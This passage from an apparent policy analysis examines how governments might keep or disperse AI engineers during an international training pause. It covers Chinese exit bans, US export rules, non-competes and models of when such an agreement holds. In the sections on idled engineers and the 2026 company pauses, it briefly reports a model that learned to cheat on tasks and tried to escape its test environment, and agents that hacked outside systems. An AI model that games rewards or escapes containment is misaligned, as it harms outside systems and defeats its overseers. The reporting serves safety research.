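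In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. This probably makes officials more willing to approve an executive's own trips, because an executive whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come home.

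Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the government has published no list, so it is unclear how many people need approval. No one has measured the effect of the rules. They could backfire, because engineers who want an international career may leave while still too junior to need approval, and Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done well at bringing talent home but that these returns now looked like "one way journeys".

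### Exit bans under Order No. 841

China also has a published rule on exit bans. Its cabinet, the State Council, issued Order No. 841 in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), applies to citizens who violate rules on export control or on technology imports and exports. The commerce ministry or another central department may forbid them to leave if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Immigration authorities carry out the ban. The department must give the person its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

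The text of China's exit rules requires a violation before someone can be banned from leaving, although Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* describes the exit bans as covering people who merely possess sensitive technological knowledge. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, say that authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer.

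But an AI engineer might easily commit a violation. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They also tell companies to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins an overseas competitor, and a group move abroad would involve both.

CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that a draft published on 16 October would also add 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled technologies, including advanced models, autonomous agents and methods for managing large computing clusters. One of its criteria is training computation of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models online, but Chinese companies would need permission to hand over the models or the expertise to copy them.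 An engineer who explained to a foreign employer how such a model was trained could then be breaking the law. A separate regulation on outbound investment already forbids transferring restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad, according to Chambers' *Quick Review on the State Council's New Outbound Investment Regulation*.

Article 4's bans for other offenses last six months to three years, but the technology ban has no set length. The government has issued no guidance on how to apply it, according to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even the basic protections in the text. China's internet regulator has said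 that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers.

The order mostly formalizes existing practice. In March 2026, before the order, Chinese authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China. Meta had agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by a Japanese export control body, says the new order provides an explicit legal basis for such bans. The Manus case suggests Beijing uses exit bans when a whole company might leave, which is also when the risk of proliferation during a pause would be greatest.

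### American limits on helping foreigners

The United States has no comparable travel list. Its closest recent measure is an October 2022 Commerce Department rule that barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a license, even if they used no American products. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. The restriction on US persons took effect five days after the department announced it.

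Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. According to the Financial Times, the memory chip maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. Some people kept their jobs and changed their citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

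Nobody has published a full count of who resigned, who stayed and who gave up a passport or green card. The rule removed some experienced people quickly. It did not stop the work, since SMIC's 7-nanometer chip appeared in a Huawei phone less than a year later. It also did not apply to Chinese engineers who had trained in California and gone home without becoming permanent residents.

A second set of rules governs what foreigners may learn inside the United States. When a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, this counts as an export to the employee's country, called a "deemed export", and the company may need a license. The rules exempt permanent residents and refugees, and they do not apply to published research. Scher and colleagues list the deemed export rules among the existing laws a government could use to contain restricted research. During a pause, the rules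 would do little to prevent emigration, because they don't restrict what idled engineers already know about how the last models were trained.

Nuclear law is a closer model for a ban on helping foreigners with frontier training. Under a federal regulation called Part 810, Americans need the Energy Department's authorization to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly. The regulation gives general permission for ordinary reactor work in many friendly countries, but help with enrichment needs specific approval. A willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

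Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company without the required authorization. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a two-year sentence. According to prosecutors, he had been doing this since 1997, so the government took nearly two decades to stop him. Enforcers of a pause would also have to watch for middlemen like Ho, who could assemble a team abroad one consultant at a time.

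The United States places further limits on former intelligence staff. After several American hackers went to work for the United Arab Emirates, three agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle criminal charges. In 2022 Congress barred people who had held certain intelligence posts from doing security work for foreign governments for 30 months after leaving. It is hard to tell how well the ban works, because the public rarely learns who turned down an offer. The ban also applies to people who accepted restrictions when they took a government job, whereas AI engineers at private companies have accepted no such restrictions and might reasonably object if a government imposed them afterward.

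### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan restricts travel and recruitment to protect its chip industry. Under a 2022 law, people who work on key technologies with substantial government funding need approval to visit mainland China, and the requirement can last for three years after they leave the job. Passing such technology to China is punishable by up to 12 years in prison. In 2021, the labor ministry told job sites to remove listings for work in China.

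Chinese companies found ways around these rules. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said that SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as cover to hire engineers in Taiwan. Banning open recruitment seems to have led some companies to recruit in secret, so an engineer may not know who the real employer is.

South Korea lets companies do more of the enforcement. Since 2022, a company with strategic technology has been able to designate key specialists, sign contracts that limit their moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for their travel records. But enforcement can be slow. In July 2022, a researcher who had agreed not to join a rival for two years left the memory chip maker SK Hynix and went to the American company Micron. A Seoul court ordered the researcher to stop working there or be fined 10 million won (about $7,500) a day, but the order came in early 2024, when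 only about five months of the two years remained.

### Contracts that delay a move

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce non-compete agreements like the one at SK Hynix against employees, even if they signed in another state. Companies there can sue over stolen files, but they can't stop engineers from using their experience at a competitor.

British courts enforce non-competes that are no wider than an employer reasonably needs. Employers often pay departing staff to stay away from work, which makes the restriction easier to bear and defend. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior technical staff if the employer pays them every month.

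A one-year paid restriction would cover roughly all of Plan A's first stop and could reduce poaching by companies preparing for the restart. But under the MIRI draft, it would expire long before the pause ended. A judge in London could do little about an engineer working for a company in Abu Dhabi, except perhaps fine the engineer or seize their British assets.

### A duty not to assist, anywhere

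The MIRI draft goes further than any of these rules. Article VIII requires member states not to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and lists funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing among the forms of assistance. According to Scher and colleagues, the list is meant to cover work that spans several countries. A company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have a duty to act.

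Article IX would require each state to set penalties strong enough to deter its researchers. The coalition could also monitor the employment of people who had done restricted research. Researchers could ask the coalition in advance whether a project was legal, and states would provide a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might want to treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

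According to MIRI, anyone from a member state who helped with banned research would be breaking the law wherever they did it, and researchers who moved to a non-participating state would still risk arrest. But the draft places the duty not to assist on states. It requires each one to prevent prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which does not clearly cover an American engineer living in Abu Dhabi.

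The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply their criminal laws against chemical weapons to their own nationals anywhere in the world. Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft have no such clause, but negotiators could easily add one.

Even with that clause, the ban would not reach some of the engineers most likely to leave. If India stayed outside the agreement, it would not be bound to enforce the ban against an Indian engineer who had worked in San Francisco on an H-1B visa and then gone home. The United States could try to claim jurisdiction because the know-how came from an American company, but India might well refuse to extradite the engineer. The ban would bind American citizens most firmly, but they are probably the least likely to leave.

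Engineers whom the ban did cover could face serious consequences. Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot living in Australia, in 2022 at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa about a decade earlier, which he denies. The Australian government approved his extradition in December 2024, and he challenged the decision in court. An engineer who joined a program outside the agreement might have to avoid every member state for life, even if their parents lived in one.

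### How far a criminal ban would cut research

Scher estimates that criminalization would reduce effort on frontier research to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. The estimate is based on reasoning rather than data. People and companies usually obey the law, partly because they fear getting caught. Banned work would probably also acquire a stigma, and investors would withdraw. Scher warns that the figure is speculative and depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. The MIRI draft leaves most enforcement details to each state.

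The low end of the range seems to require almost every state with serious AI researchers to join. If 5 percent of frontier research took place in states outside the agreement and continued as before, total effort could not fall below 5 percent of its previous level, even if everyone else complied. The low end also allows for more violations than emigration alone would cause. In the earlier example, only 0.4 percent of the idled engineers went to non-participating states.

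Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A ban would therefore probably work well on companies, because inspectors can see their clusters and payrolls. It would be weaker against small groups. Ho's long career as a recruiter shows how slowly a government may notice people who work through private consulting.

Knowledge of software can be hard to control by law. Scher and colleagues cite the US rules that treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996. The encryption program PGP still spread around the world after its release in 1991. Anyone could run PGP on a home computer, but large AI experiments need far more computing power, so a ban on AI research would probably hold better for those experiments than for the ideas and small programs behind them.

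AI agents also make the percentage harder to interpret. If human research hours fell to 1 percent of their former level, but each remaining researcher directed agents that did the work of ten people (a hypothetical figure), effective effort would be closer to 10 percent.

### The right to leave and unequal treatment

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the United States has ratified and China has only signed, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may limit this right by law when necessary for reasons such as national security. The UN committee that interprets the treaty has said that a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. Restricting people's travel based on how important their work is looks very similar to what the committee described. A travel ban that follows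 a proven violation is easier to defend.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar case in 2006. For years, Russia had refused to issue a passport to Bartik, a former employee of a rocket design bureau, because he had seen classified material. The court ruled against Russia, reasoning in part that a person who wants to reveal secrets can do so without going abroad.

That reasoning is weaker for AI engineers, because much of their valuable knowledge is tacit. Keeping an engineer at home would make it much harder to train a foreign team, even though it would not protect files. A government could use this argument to justify restricting a few people for a limited time, but restricting 10,000 people for decades would be much harder to justify.

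American law gives the government some power to restrict where citizens travel. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. In 2017 the State Department barred the use of US passports for travel to North Korea without special permission. The government could try a similar ban for a state with an unrestricted AI program, though a ban on visiting the Emirates would affect far more people than the North Korea ban did. A ban on publishing or teaching AI research would face a separate challenge under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the government can treat privately created nuclear information as secret from the start, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

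Rules based on nationality also cause resentment and may drive people away. In a survey by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, published in 2023, 72 percent of 1,304 American faculty of Chinese descent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ended in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics failed. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may be overrepresented. Still, a pause that treated foreign-born engineers as suspects could increase the emigration it was meant to prevent. Applying the same limits to everyone who had worked on a frontier run would be fairer and would also cover citizens who wanted to sell their skills.

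### Leaving before the rules take effect

People who expect a restriction may leave before it starts. About 30,000 people fled East Germany in July 1961 amid rumors that the government would close the border, and the government began building the Berlin Wall the next month. An AI pause would probably follow months or years of public negotiation, which would give engineers time to move. The people most determined to continue would be among those who left early, perhaps along with whole teams that had enough money to start a company.

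The United States avoided this in 2022 by announcing its chip rule only days before it took effect. A treaty can't come as such a surprise. Governments could restrict travel during the talks, but they would be limiting people's freedom for the sake of an agreement that might never exist. They could do less harm by extending the 60 days that H-1B holders have to find a new job, and by asking companies to promise continued pay before the talks begin.

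### States that can order people to stay

China would start a pause with a travel list and an exit-ban law, and the United States would have neither. This would probably give China only a small advantage in a later restart, though American officials might worry that China would keep its engineers while theirs dispersed. In the earlier example, a perfect exit ban would keep the 40 emigrants in the country, but it would not affect the other 1,960 people who left their employers and broke up their teams. Iraq's weapons scientists fell behind even though the country forbade them to travel.

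The 40 matter far more for proliferation, and China's controls on them would also help the other members, because an engineer who could not leave Hangzhou could not move to the Gulf to join a program there. The United States might want China to keep some of its restrictions during a pause, despite the harm to the engineers.

The same restrictions would make it harder to verify that China was complying. Whistleblowers could not easily accept asylum if their families needed official approval to leave the country. Officials could put a covert program's staff on the travel list without raising suspicion, since many honest engineers would already be on it. Inspectors could ask for the right to interview listed people abroad, accompanied by their families, as the UN sought to do with Iraqi scientists. A government with nothing to hide would lose little by agreeing, except that some of those people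 might not return.

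## Keeping teams together or letting them disperse

Travel rules can stop engineers from leaving the country, but they can't keep a training team working together. Whether a team stays together during a pause depends mostly on who pays its members and what work they have left. Governments could leave this to the companies or decide for themselves whether they want to preserve the teams.

A team that stays together and still has a cluster shortens its state's breakout time, and the other states in the agreement would know it. If the team scatters, a breakout takes longer, but so does a lawful restart, and a few engineers may take what they know to a state outside the agreement.

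It is much safer for a team to disperse at home than abroad. If fifty engineers each joined a different hospital or bank in their own country, they would be of little use for a restart or a breakout, and they would pass no knowledge to a foreign program. Dispersal at home might suit a government that wanted a very long pause, but it would badly hurt one that expected to resume training next year.

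### Ways to employ idled engineers

The simplest arrangement is for companies to keep their staff and move them to safety research and to running existing models. Safety research would keep some rare skills in use, because it often involves the same methods as frontier training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model on 80 reinforcement learning tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on, to see whether learning to cheat would make a model dangerous in other situations. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other computers. A reinforcement learning team that spent a pause on experiments like this would stay in practice, but inspectors would have trouble telling them from attempts to make a model more capable.

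The funded placements in safer research that MIRI proposes would keep a team together, under a new employer, if the coalition sent all its members to one institute. If it sent each member to a different biology or climate laboratory, the engineers would stay in the country but the team would break up.

Pay could also depend on compliance. If a company held back $200,000 of a $500,000 salary each year and released it only to engineers who had stayed out of restricted research, an engineer would have $1 million at stake after five years. That might keep someone out of an illegal startup at home, but it wouldn't compete with the $10 million that a rich foreign government could offer a chosen recruit. In a one-year pause, the sum would be too small to matter much. The penalty should fall on individuals, because if a whole team lost its savings when one member cheated, everyone would have a reason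 to keep quiet. Ordinary company shares create a worse incentive, because they would probably jump in value if the pause collapsed.

Another possibility is a joint institute where, for example, Americans and Chinese work on alignment side by side. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is a partial precedent. China and the United States are both members, and members build many of the parts, partly so that their industries learn how. An AI institute would also spread know-how among its members, which the leading state would dislike. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a shared laboratory would probably narrow that gap. But foreign colleagues would quickly notice if somebody stopped coming to work.

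If governments had no policy, companies with healthy revenue would keep some of their training staff and let others go to trading firms, startups or foreign employers. This might work well enough for a year.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic moved people in 2026

Both companies stopped part of their training in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had already moved many people to other work that spring. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to protect its systems. About 150 product engineers, perhaps 4 or 5 percent of the workforce at the time, switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

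In April Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. The people who had built the tasks spent the freeze testing and repairing them, and the company flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as opportunities to cheat.

The summer pauses followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved. Its engineers rebuilt the research clusters with stronger isolation and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. Extra monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.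 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety, but OpenAI did not say how many people moved.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August.

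In all these cases, much of the temporary work was close to the engineers' normal jobs. Distributed-systems engineers are used to securing clusters, and the people who wrote the reinforcement learning tasks were used to repairing them. Pre-training researchers probably had to adapt the most.

But these episodes are weak evidence about a pause of several years. The staff kept their salaries, shares and colleagues, and they knew they would soon return to their old work. Rivals were still training, so nobody expected the industry to stop. The engineers also had little time to forget anything. At the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed's aircraft factory, two idle weeks would raise the labor needed for the same job by only about 0.6 percent. The companies had an obvious backlog of security work, too. A year or two into a pause, companies would probably run out of urgent repairs, and engineers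 might then wonder whether their jobs had a future.

### American weapons laboratories after 1992

The United States has been keeping experts at work after their main activity stopped for much longer. It conducted its last full nuclear test in September 1992. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that autumn, President Clinton extended it, and in 1993 Congress ordered a program, known as Stockpile Stewardship, to maintain the weapons without testing them.

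The Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program for ten years, roughly twice that in today's money. The money covered the weapons factories as well as the three main laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The three laboratories employed between 20,000 and 25,000 people in total in the early 1990s and now employ more than 35,000, though many of them do unrelated work. By 2024 the government was spending about $19 billion a year on nuclear weapons work, much of it to refurbish old warheads and replace old factories.

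Los Alamos set up a multiyear course in which experienced designers taught new ones. In 1999 a commission led by a retired admiral, Henry Chiles, warned that the workforce was aging and that the laboratories had to train successors before the last people with testing experience retired. The laboratory directors still report every year on whether they need a full test to be confident in the weapons, and for decades they answered that they did not.

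The factories did worse. When the government decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, it needed a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Federal auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the people who knew it had retired or left. Workers at a new factory followed the old process as closely as they could, but the material came out wrong. Engineers found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential and that modern cleaning had removed it. The problem cost about $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year. The original workers had not identified the impurity as important, and the records did not list it as such, so keeping the staff might not have prevented the failure, but keeping the production line open probably would have.

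Even with this spending, a return to testing would have been slow. The government has allowed 6 to 10 months for a simple underground test and 24 to 36 months for one with full instruments in its planning documents. The United States kept its designers but accepted this delay, mostly because the test site and its crews had little to do.

The comparison with AI has an important weakness, because the United States kept its weapons in service and the laboratories always had real work to do. During a pause, existing AI models would provide similar work, but mainly for the engineers who run them. Foreign governments also objected to the American arrangement. India refused to sign the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because the treaty left the nuclear powers free to keep refining their weapons in laboratories. A pause that let the leading AI states keep their training teams would be open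 to the same complaint.

### The same team after one year and after five

The earlier coverage formula, which gives the chance that a place has at least one person from every specialty, can show how much retention matters over time. All the figures in this example are invented. The team again has 50 people, with five in each of ten specialties. Each year, 10 percent leave if the company pays them to stay, and 40 percent leave if it doesn't. Nobody returns, and the company hires no replacements. The industry as a whole has 2,000 engineers, who leave at the same rates, and 2 percent of those who leave go to one non-participating state. That state starts with nobody in any of the ten specialties.

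| Case | All specialties at home after 1 year | After 5 years | All specialties abroad after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team kept together, 10% leave each year | over 0.99 | 0.89 | about 1 in 65,000 | 0.12 |
| Team scatters, 40% leave each year | 0.90 | about 1 in 60,000 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Team kept together, but ten members, one from each specialty, move abroad at the start | over 0.99 | 0.75 | certain on arrival | depends on whether they train successors |

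After one year, even a team that had lost 40 percent of its members would probably still have someone in every specialty. After five years, it would have about four people left. A retention policy therefore matters much more for a long pause than for a short one, at least domestically.

The block move is the exception, because it does most of its damage on the first day, when the foreign state gains a complete team. The company hardly notices the loss in the first year. The foreign team would be fragile, however. If each of its ten members had an independent 10 percent chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all ten would stay that long would be only 35 percent, so the host would have to train replacements quickly. A company would defend against a block move better by finding out which groups were talking about leaving than by spreading retention money evenly over 10,000 people.

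If half the people who had left the scattered team agreed to come back after five years, the chance of covering all ten specialties would rise from 1 in 60,000 to about 81%. So a government that couldn't afford to keep a team together might get much of the benefit by keeping a list of former members and paying them a modest retainer to return if asked. The list would also help inspectors, though a rival would see the retainer as a plan to restart.

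None of these numbers allow for forgetting, which would set back even a team with every specialty present, as it did Iraq's bomb designers.

### Departing engineers as a form of diffusion

How much a foreign program gains also depends on what else it can learn from. Engineers are one channel among several, alongside published papers, copied products and stolen files. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, groups everything that a lagging country learns from the leader under the name "diffusion". In his model of two countries, the follower's progress each month is:

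progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the follower is far behind and slows to zero as the follower catches up.

Gan takes two numbers from the AI Futures Project. The follower starts six months behind, and it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A follower that relied only on its own research, at a constant speed, would close that gap in six months. If it needs 12, most of its early progress must come from a source that shrinks as it catches up. In Gan's calibrated model, that source is diffusion, which supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start and closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month.

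The 81 percent therefore follows from the two assumed numbers and is sensitive to them, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lead with the same 12-month catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

Gan doesn't model staff moves, so applying the model to engineers requires another assumption. In the simpler version, the follower catches up in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the gap when the leader stops and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If engineers who change countries carry a tenth of all diffusion, stopping all of them would add only about 0.6 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Under the same assumption, a badly managed pause that tripled the number who left would shorten it to about 10.9 months. Halving all diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months in Gan's full model.

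This probably understates what recruits are worth during a pause. Diffusion in the model stops once the follower catches up, but an engineer who knows how to run a large cluster is still useful afterward, so part of the gain should be counted as part of the follower's own research. If recruits doubled the speed of that research, the simpler version of the model would give a catch-up time of about eight months. Most of the gain would also last, whereas a published paper becomes less useful as the follower learns its contents.

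Gan also finds that a follower would catch up faster the longer a pause lasts, assuming each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months while both stop training. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch the leader in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would take 5.7 months. The MIRI draft would require tracking new chips and monitoring their use, so a secret program under those rules would probably gain computing power much more slowly than Gan assumes.

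### How a slow restart could undermine the agreement

Unexpectedly, the same model implies that keeping teams together might help the agreement last. Gan assumes that a government that catches the other side cheating will restart its own training, and that this threat is what discourages cheating.

His example gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If a cheater is caught in time, both race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32 percent. Monitoring good enough to achieve this costs more when the follower needs less time to catch up, and the agreement fails if the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each side gains from cooperating. In the example, the agreement can hold only if the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months longer than the time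 the leader takes to restart.

If the leader can restart at once, this condition holds until about month 19 of the pause. With a one-month restart delay it holds until month 15, and with a two-month delay until month 11. Since the follower needs 12 months at the beginning, a delay of more than about five months would make the agreement fail on the first day. A company that had let its team disperse might easily need longer than that to rehire people and get a cluster working again.

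These dates are unreliable. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32 with an instant restart. But the direction seems right, because a government that can't respond to cheating can do little to deter it, and its officials would know this before they signed. The benefit applies mainly to the side that complies, because a cheater with an intact team would also move faster.

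Gan's model also offers some support for joint safety research. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify this, cooperation would become more valuable, and the agreement in his example would last until about month 25 instead of month 19. A joint institute would be one way to both do the research and verify it.

### Comparing the policies

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far. To estimate costs, we assume that 10,000 people need work, at $500,000 each in the companies and $200,000 to $500,000 each in placements.

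| Policy | Know-how kept for a restart | Know-how reaching others | Detecting covert work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep staff on safety research and existing models | High after one year, moderate after five | Low, except through block moves | Easy to find people, hard to check what they do | About $5 billion, mostly from company revenue |
| Funded placements | Low if people go separately, higher if teams go together | Low | Easy to find people, and their new work looks unlike training | $2 billion to $5 billion of public money |
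| Pay that depends on compliance | Little effect alone | Lower, except against very rich recruiters | Better if people who report violations keep their pay | Almost nothing if held back from salaries |
| Joint institutes | High for those hired | High among members, low outside | Best, because foreigners work in the same building | About $500 million for 1,000 people, plus a cluster |
| No policy | Moderate after one year, very low after five | Highest | Worst, because people scatter | No direct cost |

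For a stop of about a year, like the first one in Plan A, keeping people at their companies looks clearly best. The companies can afford it, they already know how to move staff to safety work, and the know-how would barely decay. Breakout time would be short, so inspectors would have to watch closely, but that might be tolerable for a year.

The case for keeping teams together is much weaker if the pause lasts decades. Companies might run out of money or patience, and each year the teams would know less about how to train a current model, while rivals would still worry about them. It would make more sense to place people individually in other fields, while states keep a small number in practice as inspectors and safety researchers. The coalition would have to place people in full-time work, unlike the Moscow science center, whose part-time grants also helped weapons institutes survive.

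A pause of unknown length is the hardest case, and the MIRI draft would create one. Keeping people at their companies at first and moving them into placements as the pause went on would avoid an early exodus, but if everyone could see that retention was going to end, the companies would lose their best people first.

Finke points out that developers who expected an agreement to end on a fixed date could use its last months to prepare for a burst of training. Teams that had stayed at their companies would do this work. They could write code, collect data and plan experiments without breaking a limit on computation, so the agreement might have to restrict preparation as well.

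### When only one state can hold its teams together

Besides its exit bans, China can strongly pressure the companies that employ its AI researchers, while the United States would have to rely mostly on money and persuasion. If American teams scattered and Chinese teams did not, China would have an advantage even if both countries resumed training on the same day. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. An American company that took six months longer than its Chinese rivals to rebuild its team would therefore lose its whole lead, even if nobody had violated the pause.

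The United States would anticipate this, and might refuse to sign, demand an early end, or build a reserve of engineers in its defense agencies. Any of these would make China more suspicious. China would have a similar worry if American companies used their wealth to keep everyone while poorer Chinese companies had to lay people off.

In Gan's example, a lopsided outcome can also remove the threat that discourages cheating. He assumes that if the agreement broke down and both countries raced, each would end up with half of the strategic control. With his other numbers unchanged, a country that expected less than about a third would be better off not restarting at all, so its rival could cheat safely. Even if the leader expected only 60 percent, the follower would gain so little from the agreement that it would hold for only about three months. If the leader expected 45 percent, the agreement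 would last until about month 26, longer than in the equal case. Weakening the stronger side somewhat might therefore help, provided it didn't go too far or slow that side's restart much.

The value of an intact team would depend on the rules for leaving the agreement. Under Finke's four-month notice period, a state with its teams in place could start training as soon as the notice ran out, while its rival was still hiring. Under MIRI's proposal, a departing state would spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters and other assets for building superintelligence. Even a complete team would then have little to train models on, so its state's advantage in staff would matter much less.

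States could also limit the imbalance directly, for example by agreeing on how many former training staff each could keep at sites with large clusters and letting inspectors check the names. Each government has some interest in the other side's engineers having decent work at home. If American engineers left for the Gulf, the program they joined would threaten China as well. But neither government would want the other's engineers to practice on a cluster every day. Placing engineers individually in unrelated research comes closest to satisfying both interests, but a company hoping to restart training would like that option least.
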